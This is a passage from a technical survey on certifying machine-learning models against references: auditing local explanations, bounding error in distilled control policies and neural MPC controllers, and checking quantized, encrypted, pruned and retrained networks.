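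*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) certifies a model's predictions and explanations together. It uses conformal methods, which use past cases to set limits that hold for new cases with a stated probability. The method certifies the conditions in which explanations are both faithful and stable, and identifies those in which the predictions are still reliable but the explanations have failed. A lender that checked only its predictions would miss these failures. The guarantees assume that new cases resemble past ones, apart from a limited shift, and the system abstains when conditions change too much. Like the PAC trees, the method gives a statistical guarantee but no worst-case bound.

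### When the auditor cannot choose the inputs

All the query-based tests above let the auditor submit any input. But a consumer group checking a lender's explanations may have only the decisions and explanations that real applicants received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what an auditor can learn from such records.

In this framework, each explanation consists of a region around an applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions there. An explanation is poor if its rule is wrong for more than a chosen share of the applicants in its region. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation for each, and has to estimate how many of the explanations are poor.

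The auditor can check an explanation only against other applicants in the same region. If a region contains one applicant in a million, there is only about a 1% chance that a sample of 10,000 includes anyone else from it. The lender could then invent the explanation with little risk that the records would contradict it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that every auditing method needs a sample size roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of applicants in any explained region. With a much smaller sample, any method fails at least a third of the time on some model and set of explanations. This holds even when the regions are boxes and each rule predicts the same decision throughout its box. They also give a method that succeeds with a sample of about the required size. It splits the applicants into two groups and uses one group to check the explanations given to the other.

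#### How small the regions can be

An example with data spread evenly over three nested spheres shows how small λ can become. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite on the other two. The explainer chooses a ball around a point on the outer sphere and separates the decisions inside the ball with a flat boundary.

A large ball contains curved parts of several spheres, which no flat boundary can separate well, while a small ball contains very little data. In d dimensions, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion, so the auditor would need a sample on the order of a billion applicants.

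The spheres are artificial, and the gaps between them depend on the number of dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of images are similarly local, since a map of the important pixels in one photograph is unlikely to apply to another. They did not measure this. They are more optimistic about tables with few features, where a method called Anchors can give explanations that an auditor can check. Anchors looks for a large box in which the decision rarely changes. Their results do not cover SHAP, which does not specify a region or a rule.

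#### What kind of access would help

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the auditor needs more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data. They leave open how much would be enough.

For some purposes, permission to choose the inputs may be enough. The auditor could invent 459 applications inside an explained region and run Havasi and colleagues' test on them, even if real applicants rarely fall there. This works only if the lender answers with the same model it uses for real decisions. The test would measure the share of the region's volume where the explanation is right, rather than the share of real applicants for whom it is right.

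To measure the share of applicants, the auditor also has to know who applies. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how to learn the average decision in a neighbourhood around each input from random examples. Their results apply directly to Anchors, because the average decision in a box shows how often the explanation is right. They find that learning this average can be impossible even for someone who knows the model completely, since it depends on how many applicants fall in each part of the neighbourhood.

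They also give an exact condition for when learning is possible. Call a set of inputs separated if none of them lies in another's neighbourhood. Two numbers then have to be finite:

- the size of the largest separated set on which the possible models can produce every combination of decisions
- the size of the largest separated set in which, under one possible model, every input has a neighbour with the opposite decision

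The required sample grows roughly in proportion to these numbers. A space with many features can contain very many small, separate neighbourhoods, so the result supports Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's conclusion.

### Using explanations to audit the model

An auditor who trusts the explanations can use them to learn about the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decisions depend on a feature such as an applicant's postcode. Without explanations, the auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode, but might need many pairs to find one where the decisions differ.

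For a linear classifier, one counterfactual explanation (the closest input that would receive the opposite decision) is enough to check whether the classifier uses a feature such as postcode. Each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so if the postcode does not change, its weight is zero.

Other explanations are less informative. In the worst case, Anchors give the auditor no more information about a linear classifier than its decisions do, although typical Anchors helped considerably in experiments. For a decision tree, the explanation can be an input's path to its leaf, and the auditor then needs a number of queries at most proportional to the number of nodes. All of these results assume that the provider tells the truth, which an auditor of the explanations cannot take for granted.

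Even a true explanation may reveal very little about a model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of models that would give the same prediction for an applicant to a less complex set. By this standard, many popular explanations are uninformative unless the model is known to be simple. For example, the slope of a model's output at one applicant doesn't limit what the model can output for a slightly different applicant if the output can bend sharply in between.

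Günther and colleagues propose two remedies. The provider can disclose a property of the model, such as a limit on how fast its output changes or the depth of a tree. Or it can guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region. They doubt that current local explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, unless providers add such information.

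## Checking distilled policies and learned controllers

A policy is a model that maps situations to actions. Unlike with the models in earlier sections, its actions affect its later inputs. The lender's decision on one application hardly changes the next application. But suppose the lender also uses a policy to set each customer's credit limit every month. The limit affects how much the customer owes a month later, and the policy uses that debt to set the next limit.

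A distilled policy is a smaller policy trained to imitate a larger or slower one, which serves as the reference. Engineers use one when the original is too slow for the hardware, uses too much memory or is too complicated to inspect. The methods described so far can bound the difference between the two policies' actions in any one situation, but small differences at each step may still add up to a large one.

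### How small differences accumulate

The state of a system is a list of numbers that describes its situation, such as a car's position and speed. The next state depends on the current state and the action, which we can write as F(state, action). Start two copies of the system in the same state, and let the learned policy f control one and the reference f0 control the other. After some steps, the first copy is in state x and the second in state x0. One step later, the difference between them is

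F(x, f(x)) − F(x0, f0(x0)) = [F(x, f(x)) − F(x, f0(x))] + [F(x, f0(x)) − F(x0, f0(x0))]

The first bracket compares two actions in the same state. If the actions differ by at most ε, and the next state changes by at most Lu per unit of change in the action, this bracket is at most Lu·ε. The second bracket compares what the reference does from two different states. If the distance between two states grows by a factor of at most a per step under the reference, this bracket is at most a times the current gap. So

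new gap ≤ a · old gap + Lu·ε

The gap starts at zero, so it is at most Lu·ε after one step and Lu·ε·(1 + a) after two. After T steps,

gap ≤ Lu·ε·(1 + a + ... + a^(T−1)) = Lu·ε·(a^T − 1)/(a − 1)

If a = 1, the sum has T equal terms and the bound is Lu·ε·T.

Suppose ε = 0.01, Lu = 1 and T = 50. The bound on the gap is 11.6 when a = 1.1 and 0.5 when a = 1. When a = 0.9, the gap never exceeds 0.1, however long the system runs. How much a certified ε limits the gap therefore depends on whether the reference steers the system back after a disturbance.

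The bound can be exact. For example, if the next state is the action plus 1.1 times the current state, and the reference always chooses 0 while the learned policy always chooses 0.01, then two copies of the system that start at 0 are about 11.6 apart after 50 steps.

The derivation requires a limit on *a* only for the reference, so the learned policy can be a decision tree whose actions jump at every threshold, as long as they stay within ε of the reference's actions.

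#### Staying inside the region

The bound holds only while the system stays in the region. The first bracket uses ε at the state the learned policy has reached, and outside the region the two policies may differ by any amount. The values of a and Lu also apply only where the assessor has established them.

An assessor can prove that the system stays inside the region if the reference's path is always further from the edge than the bound at that step. The copy under the learned policy starts inside, so the bound applies to the first step and guarantees that the copy is still inside after it. The same argument covers each later step. A margin of 0.1 is enough when a = 0.9, but when a = 1.1 the margin has to reach 11.6 by the fiftieth step, which may be more than the region allows.

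### What imitation learning guarantees

The simplest way to distil a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains the new policy on states that the reference visited. But the new policy's small errors lead it to states that the training data don't cover.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem with DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The method repeats three steps:

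1. Run the current learned policy, or a mixture of it and the reference, and record the states that occur.
2. Ask the reference what it would have done in each of them.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.

DAgger trains the learned policy on the states that the policy's own errors lead to. *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* (2018) states DAgger's guarantee as a bound on average performance, which still allows rare, serious errors. If a policy makes such an error at a random 0.01% of steps, about 10% of 1,000-step runs will contain at least one.

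*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani et al., 2018) introduced VIPER, which adapts DAgger to produce decision trees. DAgger uses only the reference's chosen actions. VIPER also uses the reference's Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after each possible action, to focus training on states where a wrong action would greatly reduce that reward. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER produces much smaller trees than DAgger, but does not achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance.

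VIPER's theoretical guarantee is weaker than DAgger's. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no training method for decision trees meets the conditions that DAgger's proof requires. They use a heuristic instead and keep the tree that performs best in cross-validation.

A tree is easier to check afterwards because its action is constant in each leaf. Tools that verify a single network can therefore find how far a neural network's output gets from that action within the leaf. An engineer could use VIPER to build the policy and a verifier to compute the worst-case bound, which VIPER does not provide.

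#### Why average error can grow even in stable systems

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz et al., 2025) proves that when a policy imitates continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle, its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system is stable and both the policy and the expert it imitates are simple. When the policy chooses from a list of discrete tokens, the error grows at most polynomially.

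This is consistent with the bound of 0.1 for a = 0.9 because the two results assume different things. The derivation above requires the actions to be within ε at every state in the region. Behaviour cloning only makes the error small at states that the reference tends to visit. To bound the gap from that information, one has to decompose it the other way, so that a describes the system under the learned policy. That policy is not guaranteed to steer back towards the right path as the reference does. A worst-case bound over a region around that path would rule out the exponential growth.

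Changes to training can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the reference's data are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies exploratory data collection and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions before it observes the state again. These methods reduce the expected error, but they don't certify a particular policy.

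### Controllers that tolerate a known error

In control engineering, the reference often has proven guarantees. Model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimization problem at every step to plan the best actions for the next several steps, subject to limits such as a maximum temperature. It carries out the first action and then plans again. Under standard assumptions, engineers can prove that the controller respects the limits and brings the system to its target. But the optimization may be too slow for a fast system or a cheap chip, so they train a network to imitate the controller.

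A robust version of MPC keeps its guarantees even if each action is disturbed by up to a chosen amount. The network's error counts as such a disturbance, so the guarantees also hold for the network if its maximum deviation from the controller is within that amount. The engineer can therefore design the reference to withstand a known deviation, whereas the lender had to judge what deviation was harmless.

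#### Validation by sampling

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables (temperature and concentration) and one action, the flow of coolant. The flow could range from 0 to 2, and the controller tolerated errors of up to 0.0051. They trained a network on 1.6 million of the controller's decisions.

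The network was validated on 34,980 simulated runs from random starting states. A run passed if the error stayed within the tolerance at every step until the system was close to its target. Each run counted as one sample because the states within a run depend on each other. The pass rate was 99.87%, which by a standard inequality gives 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs from random starting states stay within the tolerance and are therefore safe and stable.

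The zero-failure rule would need only 459 runs for the same statement, but it does not apply because about 45 runs failed. An exact binomial calculation allows for failures, and 838 runs with at most two failures would have been enough. More seriously, the procedure adds runs and tests again whenever a test fails, and the stated confidence does not account for the repeated tests.

The whole process took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The network then needed 3 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.71 seconds for the original controller.

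*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) extended the sampling method to a robot arm, because guaranteeing an error bound at every state is difficult in practice, especially for deep networks. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) reports that one later group had trouble passing the test at high probability levels, though its controller worked well in practice.

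#### Exact worst-case errors

When the system is linear and the costs are quadratic, the MPC controller's actions are a piecewise linear function of the state, and so are a ReLU network's. A solver can therefore put both in one integer program and compute their maximum deviation exactly. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) does this for six arrangements of masses connected by springs and dampers, and *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) does it for an electronic power converter. The table compares these results with those for the reactor.

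| | Hertneck and colleagues | Fabiani and Goulart | Schwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Reactor | Coupled masses | Power converter |
| State variables | 2 | 4 to 8 | 2 |
| Actions | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Range of each action | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Network size | 102 hidden units | 41 to 73 units | 100 hidden units |
| Tolerated error | 0.0051 | 0.47 to 1.78 | 0.1 |
| Largest error | Within tolerance in 99.87% of runs | 0.002 to 0.283 | 0.073 |
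| Coverage | At least 99% of runs, with 99% confidence | Every state in the region | Every state in the region |

All six of Fabiani and Goulart's networks were within their tolerances, and each computation of the maximum error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes. However, the tolerances were generous, exceeding 1.5 in two of the six systems, while the actions only range from −1 to 1. A controller that always did nothing would be off by at most 1, so it would also have passed in those two systems. This is plausible because dampers bring the masses to rest even without control. Fabiani and Goulart had also chosen a setting that tolerates larger errors but guarantees only a slower approach to the target.

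Passing this test only shows that the system ends up near its target. To prove that it reaches the target, they also required a small Lipschitz constant for the error, and two of the six networks failed. Those two performed almost as well as the original controller in simulations, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

Schwan and colleagues also tested a converter whose controller was not designed to tolerate errors. The network's worst error was 0.24, almost a quarter of the action's range, but solving a separate, harder optimization problem proved that the system was stable. A large maximum deviation therefore does not show that a controller is unstable.

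Solving time grew exponentially with the number of units in the network. Schwan and colleagues still consider this manageable, contrasting it with the 500 hours for the reactor. But those 500 hours included generating the data and training the network, and the exact encoding used by Schwan and colleagues does not cover the reactor because it is nonlinear. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) tries to make the exact method faster by tightening the limits on the variables in the mixed-integer program.

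#### Nonlinear systems in 2026

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) replaces sampling with the grid bound from the section on estimates. The training points serve as the grid, and the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the controller and the network limits how much the error can grow between grid points. The paper uses the geometric sum from the derivation above to calculate the safety margin each planned step needs, and demonstrates the method on a simulated reactor with four state variables.

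Even four variables can require a very large grid. If the two Lipschitz constants add up to 10, the error may grow by at most 0.01 between points, and each variable ranges from 0 to 1, the grid needs 500^4 points, or about 60 billion. The guarantee also requires true upper bounds on these constants, but some of the methods that Alsmeier and colleagues suggest, such as finite differences, only estimate them. The nearest training point must also lie in the same smooth piece of the controller, which dense data alone do not ensure.

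*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) measures how much higher the cost of the network's plan is than that of the best plan, instead of comparing their actions. It proves that the system approaches its target if this difference is small enough everywhere. In an example with two connected water tanks and one pump, the network's own plans satisfied all the constraints from only 39% of starting states. A correction step raised this to 99.9%, and the corrected controller was still about 105 times faster than the original.

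To bound the extra cost, Wang, Margellos and Cannon divide the region into parts and estimate a limit for each from 165 samples. With 99% confidence, each limit holds for at least 95% of the states in its part. They point out that this does not prove stability, because their theorem needs the limit to hold at every state.

### Comparing two networks in the same loop

Sometimes the reference is itself a network, such as an earlier version of the controller. Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, note that ε-equivalence compares the two networks on the same input, but after the first step they receive different inputs. They call two networks (L, ε)-conformant if, for any inputs x and x0 in the region,

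‖f(x) − f0(x0)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x0‖ + ε

Setting x = x0 bounds the ordinary deviation by ε. Conversely, if the deviation is at most ε and the reference has Lipschitz constant L, then the networks are (L, ε)-conformant by the triangle inequality.

To check the property, Habeeb and colleagues build a merged network that takes both inputs and returns two distances, one between the inputs and one between the original networks' outputs. An ordinary verifier then searches for a pair of inputs that violates the inequality.

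For a linear system, where the next state is A·x + B·u, they derive the same geometric sum as above, with the growth factor

h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·L

If the old controller provably keeps the system a certain distance from danger, and the bound on the gap is smaller than that distance, the new controller is safe for the same number of steps.

The bound can be very loose because h adds the controller's effect to the system's growth, even when the controller counteracts that growth. Suppose the next state is 1.1x + u and the reference chooses u = −0.5x. Under the reference, each step multiplies distances by 0.6, so with ε = 0.01 the gap never exceeds 0.025. But h is 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6, which gives a bound of about 270 million after 50 steps.

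The same thing happened in their main experiment, a simulated rocket landing. The state was the rocket's height (0 to 60) and speed (0 to 40), and the networks had up to 500 units per layer. With L = 1 and ε = 2, h is 1.101. The bound on the gap is 3.2 after 10 steps, but the formula gives about 30,000 after 100 steps, which is only a tenth of a second of flight. In an artificial variant where height and speed shrink on their own, h is 0.901 and the bound never exceeds about 2.02. The actual gaps were always smaller than the bounds, and Habeeb and colleagues acknowledge that they are much smaller when h is above 1.

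The tool usually found violations within seconds but took longer to complete proofs. It also settled eight pairs of small collision-avoidance networks in under a second each.

### Collision-avoidance networks and their tables

Many of the tools in earlier sections use the same test networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system looks up its advice in tables that list a score for each possible manoeuvre. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that the tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, while 45 networks that approximate them need about 3 megabytes. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that networks performed about as well as tables in simulations of related systems.

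The tables are an unusually convenient reference because they have a finite number of entries, so an assessor can run the network on all of them and find the largest deviation across them exactly. Between entries, the deviation depends on how the system reads the table. If it uses the nearest entry, its scores jump halfway between entries while the network's scores change continuously, so some deviation is unavoidable. That deviation may even be an improvement, since *Reluplex* (2017) notes that the network's continuity sometimes lets it outperform the table.

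*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) removes the gaps between entries by rounding each sensor reading to a grid that includes the table's own points before passing it to the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and a program can check them all because each network has only five input variables. This was tens of thousands of times faster than ReluVal. If the system reads the table at the nearest entry, the same enumeration would also give the network's exact maximum deviation from the table.

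Even an exact comparison with the table does not show that aircraft stay apart. The advice is a choice between a few manoeuvres, so a tiny change in the scores can switch a left turn to a right turn. Researchers therefore also analyse the aircraft and the network together over many steps. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did this for two simplified open-source systems and proved both safe. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) cites a 2022 study that, according to its title, found the "neural network compression" in an early ACAS Xu prototype unsafe.

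### Allowing a set of actions

One way to avoid accumulating error is to compare the learned policy with a set of safe actions instead of a single reference action. For a car on a motorway, the set might contain every acceleration that still leaves room to brake behind the car ahead. An engineer proves once that each allowed action leads to a state where at least one allowed action remains. A policy that always chooses from the set then stays safe indefinitely, however far it strays from any reference path.

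*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this to motorway driving. It derives the allowed actions from a controller that the proof assistant KeYmaera X has shown to be safe, and lists every kind of unsafe behaviour in two trained networks. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on a drug delivery system, describes earlier work that used the same approach for aircraft collision avoidance. It also notes that checking a network in isolation cannot show that the whole system stays safe over time. Adding the proof about the allowed actions does show this, provided that the real car or aircraft behaves like the proof's mathematical model.

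If a policy fails such a check, an engineer may be able to repair it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) turns a failed multi-step analysis into constraints on the controller's actions. It uses controllers that can be represented exactly as logic circuits, so a repair can be a local patch to the circuit. The patch can change which states the system reaches later, so the engineer has to analyse the whole loop again.

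## Checking model updates

When an organization updates a model, the version already in use is the natural reference. The two versions often share most of their structure, which suits differential verification. How closely they should agree depends on the reason for the update:

- **Conversion** moves a model to another number format or platform. The outputs should stay the same, apart from rounding.
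- **Compression** makes a model smaller. Nearly all of its behaviour should stay the same, but engineers accept some loss in return for the smaller size.
- **Retraining** fits a model to new data. Its behaviour should change where the engineers intend it to, and nowhere else.

A single tolerance would not suit all of these updates. A shift of 0.05 in the lender's repayment probabilities would suggest a bug after a change of platform, but it might be acceptable after compression. After retraining, it could be too small to justify the work.

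### Changing the floating-point format

Most programs store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. One common 16-bit format keeps 11 binary digits, so each rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u = 2^−11, or about 0.05%. If a program adds up n products and rounds after every step, the error is at most

n · u · (sum of the absolute values of the products)

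For 100 products whose absolute values add up to 10, this gives 0.49. In practice, many rounding errors cancel. If they behave like independent random errors, the total grows roughly with √n instead of n, which gives about 0.05 here. This smaller figure is probabilistic, so it doesn't bound the worst case. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) studies both worst-case and probabilistic bounds for neural networks.

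The order of the additions also affects the result, so moving to different hardware can change the outputs even if the number format stays the same.

### Quantization

Quantization replaces a network's weights, and often its activations (the outputs of its hidden units), with whole numbers of only a few bits. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, describe the most common scheme. To store a number x with F binary digits after the point, the program computes

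stored integer = clamp(round(2^F · x))
value used = stored integer / 2^F

The clamp function replaces any integer that does not fit into the available bits with the nearest one that does. With four bits, one of them for the sign, and F = 2, the available values are the multiples of 0.25 from −2 to 1.75. A weight of 1.2 becomes 1.25, while a weight of 3 becomes 1.75. The error is at most 0.125 for most numbers within the range, but it grows without limit for numbers outside the range.

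#### An error bound for one layer

A small network from the paper has a hidden unit that computes 1.2·x1 − 0.2·x2. In the region, x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.6. The quantized unit has weights of 1.25 and −0.25, and it rounds its result to a multiple of 0.25. Its inputs are also slightly too small, because it reads a stored integer as a number of sixteenths where the original reads fifteenths. The errors add up as follows:

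| Source of error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | −0.059 | −0.022 |
| Weights | −0.010 | 0.030 |
| Rounding the result | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | −0.194 | 0.133 |

The row for the weights comes from the weight differences, 0.05·x1 − 0.05·x2. Most of the total comes from rounding the result. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff cannot handle this rounding because they assume only the weights change.

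Carrying these ranges through to the output gives an error between −0.245 and 0.118. The region contains only 49 possible inputs, so you can check the bound by running both networks on each one. The largest error is 0.152, so the bound of 0.245 is valid but about 60% too high. This error occurs at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.533, where the other hidden unit has a small positive output that the quantized network rounds to zero.

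#### How QEBVerif works

QEBVerif first tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer. It distinguishes 18 combinations of unit states, compared with nine in ReluDiff, because a quantized unit can also reach the upper limit of its number format. The more accurate version of this analysis uses formulas in terms of the inputs instead of plain ranges.

If the resulting bound is too loose, QEBVerif encodes both networks exactly as a mixed-integer program. It adds the difference ranges from the first stage as constraints, which can help the solver rule out possibilities sooner. The combined method is sound and complete.

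For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds only the error in the score of the class that the original network predicts, so a successful proof does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

#### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested networks built for aircraft collision avoidance and digit recognition. The networks had 310 to 4,890 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, and used 4 to 10 bits per number. An earlier method based on semidefinite programs had handled only tiny networks, such as those with one input and ten units per layer.

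The table shows how many of 150 digit tasks each method proved without the solver. Every pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels, and the tasks were to check whether the error stayed below limits between 1 and 8.

| Hidden layers | Separate bounds, 8 bits | QEBVerif, 4 bits | QEBVerif, 6 bits | QEBVerif, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 units | 64 | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 units | 0 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
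| 3 × 100 units | 0 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 units | 1 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 units | 0 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Extra layers seem to hinder verification more than extra width, since QEBVerif proved more tasks for two layers of 512 units than for three layers of 100. QEBVerif proved only one of 150 tasks for the 4-bit version of the largest network, even though that version was almost as accurate as the original (97.71% against 97.97%). The true errors may still be small.

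Tracking the difference can make the bound worse when the rounding is very coarse. For a 4-bit aircraft network and the smallest regions, separate bounds proved 15 of 25 tasks, while the formula-based analysis proved none. The rounding allowances accumulated from layer to layer, while the quantized network's number format kept its separate bounds fairly narrow. With 8 bits, the formula-based analysis proved 24 tasks and separate bounds proved none.

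The tests of the full method covered 2,700 tasks and left out the largest digit network. Difference tracking alone proved 60.19% of the tasks. With the solver added and limited to one hour per task, the method settled 85.67%, and the extra constraints raised this to 88.59%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers could use such bounds to choose the number of bits, instead of relying on test accuracy alone.

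### Running a network on encrypted data

Some conversions change a model's operations as well as its number format. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data that only the client can decrypt, so an applicant could get a score without showing the lender their finances. The standard scheme for neural networks, CKKS, supports addition and multiplication but not ReLU. Engineers therefore replace each ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited range.

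Outside that range, the polynomial quickly grows towards infinity. Engineers usually choose the range by running the network on sample data and recording the values. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) show in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* that this can fail. They built an encrypted digit classifier with ranges from one dataset, and 5.18% of the images in another dataset of digits exceeded them. They also searched for slightly rotated and noisy versions of a larger image classifier's test images that would exceed its ranges, and found them for 46.7% of the images. When they ran some of the digit images through the encrypted network, every one that exceeded a range corrupted the output. Neither network had shown this problem on the data used to set its ranges.

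Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, treats the conversion as a differential verification problem, which means checking whether the polynomial network is equivalent to the original up to a chosen error. *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks* gave an early method for bounding this error but did not compute the polynomials. Kern, Manino and Sinz (2026), in *Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks*, introduced ZonoPoly, which computes the polynomials and uses zonotopes to prove tighter bounds. Both methods work only for ReLU networks, and neither paper showed that its bounds led to a working encrypted program.

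The newer method proves a range for every unit, fits a polynomial over that range, then bounds the output error with an extension of VeryDiff. It also supports GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that polynomials can match much more closely because it has no corner. The table compares the certified errors.

| Network | Scores on sample data (GELU) | Certified error, ReLU | Certified error, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
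| Credit applications | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.000004 |
| Digits, 4 × 256 units | −18.9 to 25.0 | 2.93 | 0.0003 |
| Images, smaller network | −13.9 to 17.2 | 49.08 | 0.93 |
| Images, larger network | −14.7 to 20.3 | 111.40 | 18.64 |

The GELU bounds are tight for the credit and digit networks, but the bound for the larger image network is too loose to guarantee that any prediction stays the same. It allows an error of up to 18.64 in each score, so a class would have to lead its rivals by more than 37, and the scores on the sample data span only 35. The conversion also reduced this network's accuracy from 77.28% to 75.13%.

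Encryption also adds random noise, which these bounds do not cover. Kern and colleagues measured this noise on sample data and found it small for the GELU networks, but they did not derive a bound that includes it, which they leave to future work.

### Pruning

The immediate effect of pruning one unit from a network is easy to bound. If the unit's output lies between 0 and U in the region, and the next layer multiplies it by w, removing the unit changes the next sum by at most |w|·U. For U = 0.3 and w = 0.5, the maximum change is 0.15. An engineer can halve this maximum by adding 0.075, the midpoint of the lost contribution, to the next unit's constant. A differential verifier can then propagate the remaining difference through the later layers. RM2PT's *VeriPrune* checks equivalence after this kind of pruning.

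Removing a unit that is off throughout the region doesn't change the network's output there. If one ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant are exactly twice another's, its output is always twice as large, so the engineer can delete it and increase the other unit's outgoing weights to compensate. *Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (Romanello and Piazza, 2024) adapts a technique for simplifying Markov chains into a pruning method that preserves a network's behaviour exactly, without data or retraining. Trained networks probably contain few exact duplicates, so an engineer who wants a much smaller network usually has to accept some change in its output.

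Even a tiny change usually rules out top-1 equivalence over a large region. Suppose that, on the unit square, the original network's score for approval exceeds its score for refusal by

x1 − 0.5 + 0.01·x2

and that pruning removes the last term. The two networks now disagree wherever x1 lies between 0.5 − 0.01·x2 and 0.5, a sliver that covers 0.5% of the square. A smaller weight would make the sliver thinner, but it would not disappear. A small region that stays away from x1 = 0.5 may miss the sliver entirely, so top-1 equivalence can still hold there.

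In the sliver, the original network's chosen class leads by at most 0.01, and the network's confidence is at most 50.25%. The networks are therefore δ-top-1 equivalent at δ = 0.51. VeryDiff proved this kind of guarantee for some of the pruned particle-jet classifiers, though at higher thresholds.

### Retraining

Retraining is useful only if it changes some of the model's outputs, so the lender has to decide where the new model may differ from the old one and bound the deviation elsewhere.

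Suppose the lender wants better predictions for self-employed applicants. It could allow deviations of up to 0.40 for them and 0.05 for everyone else. If employment status is a column in the data, the lender can split a box-shaped region into one box for each group and check each box separately.

A numerical cut-off is more awkward. Suppose the lender allows larger changes only for applicants in a narrow income band. If both models are continuous, the deviation at the edge of the band still cannot exceed 0.05. At a distance d from the edge, it is therefore at most

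0.05 + L·d

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the models. If L = 2 and the band is 0.1 wide, the deviation can reach only 0.15 in the middle. To get a change of 0.40, the engineers would have to widen the band, accept a steeper model or allow larger deviations outside it. A decision tree avoids this problem because its output can jump at the edge.

#### Protecting what the old model got right

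Engineers often don't know in advance where the old model is wrong. They can require δ-top-1 equivalence instead, but this prevents the new model from correcting any of the old model's confident mistakes.

Correctness is a better criterion where labels exist. The lender knows which past customers repaid, so it can take the applications that the old model classified correctly and require local implication in a small ball around each. The new model can then correct any old mistake, but the guarantee covers only inputs inside those balls.

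#### Churn and negative flips

In practice, engineers more often compare the two versions on a test set. Churn is the share of inputs for which the predictions differ, so it counts improvements as well as new mistakes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, focus on negative flips, which are inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls the opposite case a positive flip. The two rates determine the change in accuracy:

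change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

If 3% of the test inputs are positive flips and 1% are negative flips, accuracy rises by two percentage points, although the new model does worse on 1% of the inputs.

Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. They found that using an ensemble of networks as the old model reduced negative flips further without affecting the new model's accuracy. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), other researchers start with a strict limit on the negative flip rate, which may be zero, then relax it into a form suitable for training. Researchers also use the negative flip rate to measure what language models lose through version updates and preference training.

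Like average agreement, discussed in the first section, all these rates can miss failures outside the test set, and they don't measure the size of each change.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* moves closer to the worst case by also considering inputs where the old model was robust to small changes and the new one is not. Bounding the deviation between the two models over a ball around each input would also limit how large this loss of robustness could be.

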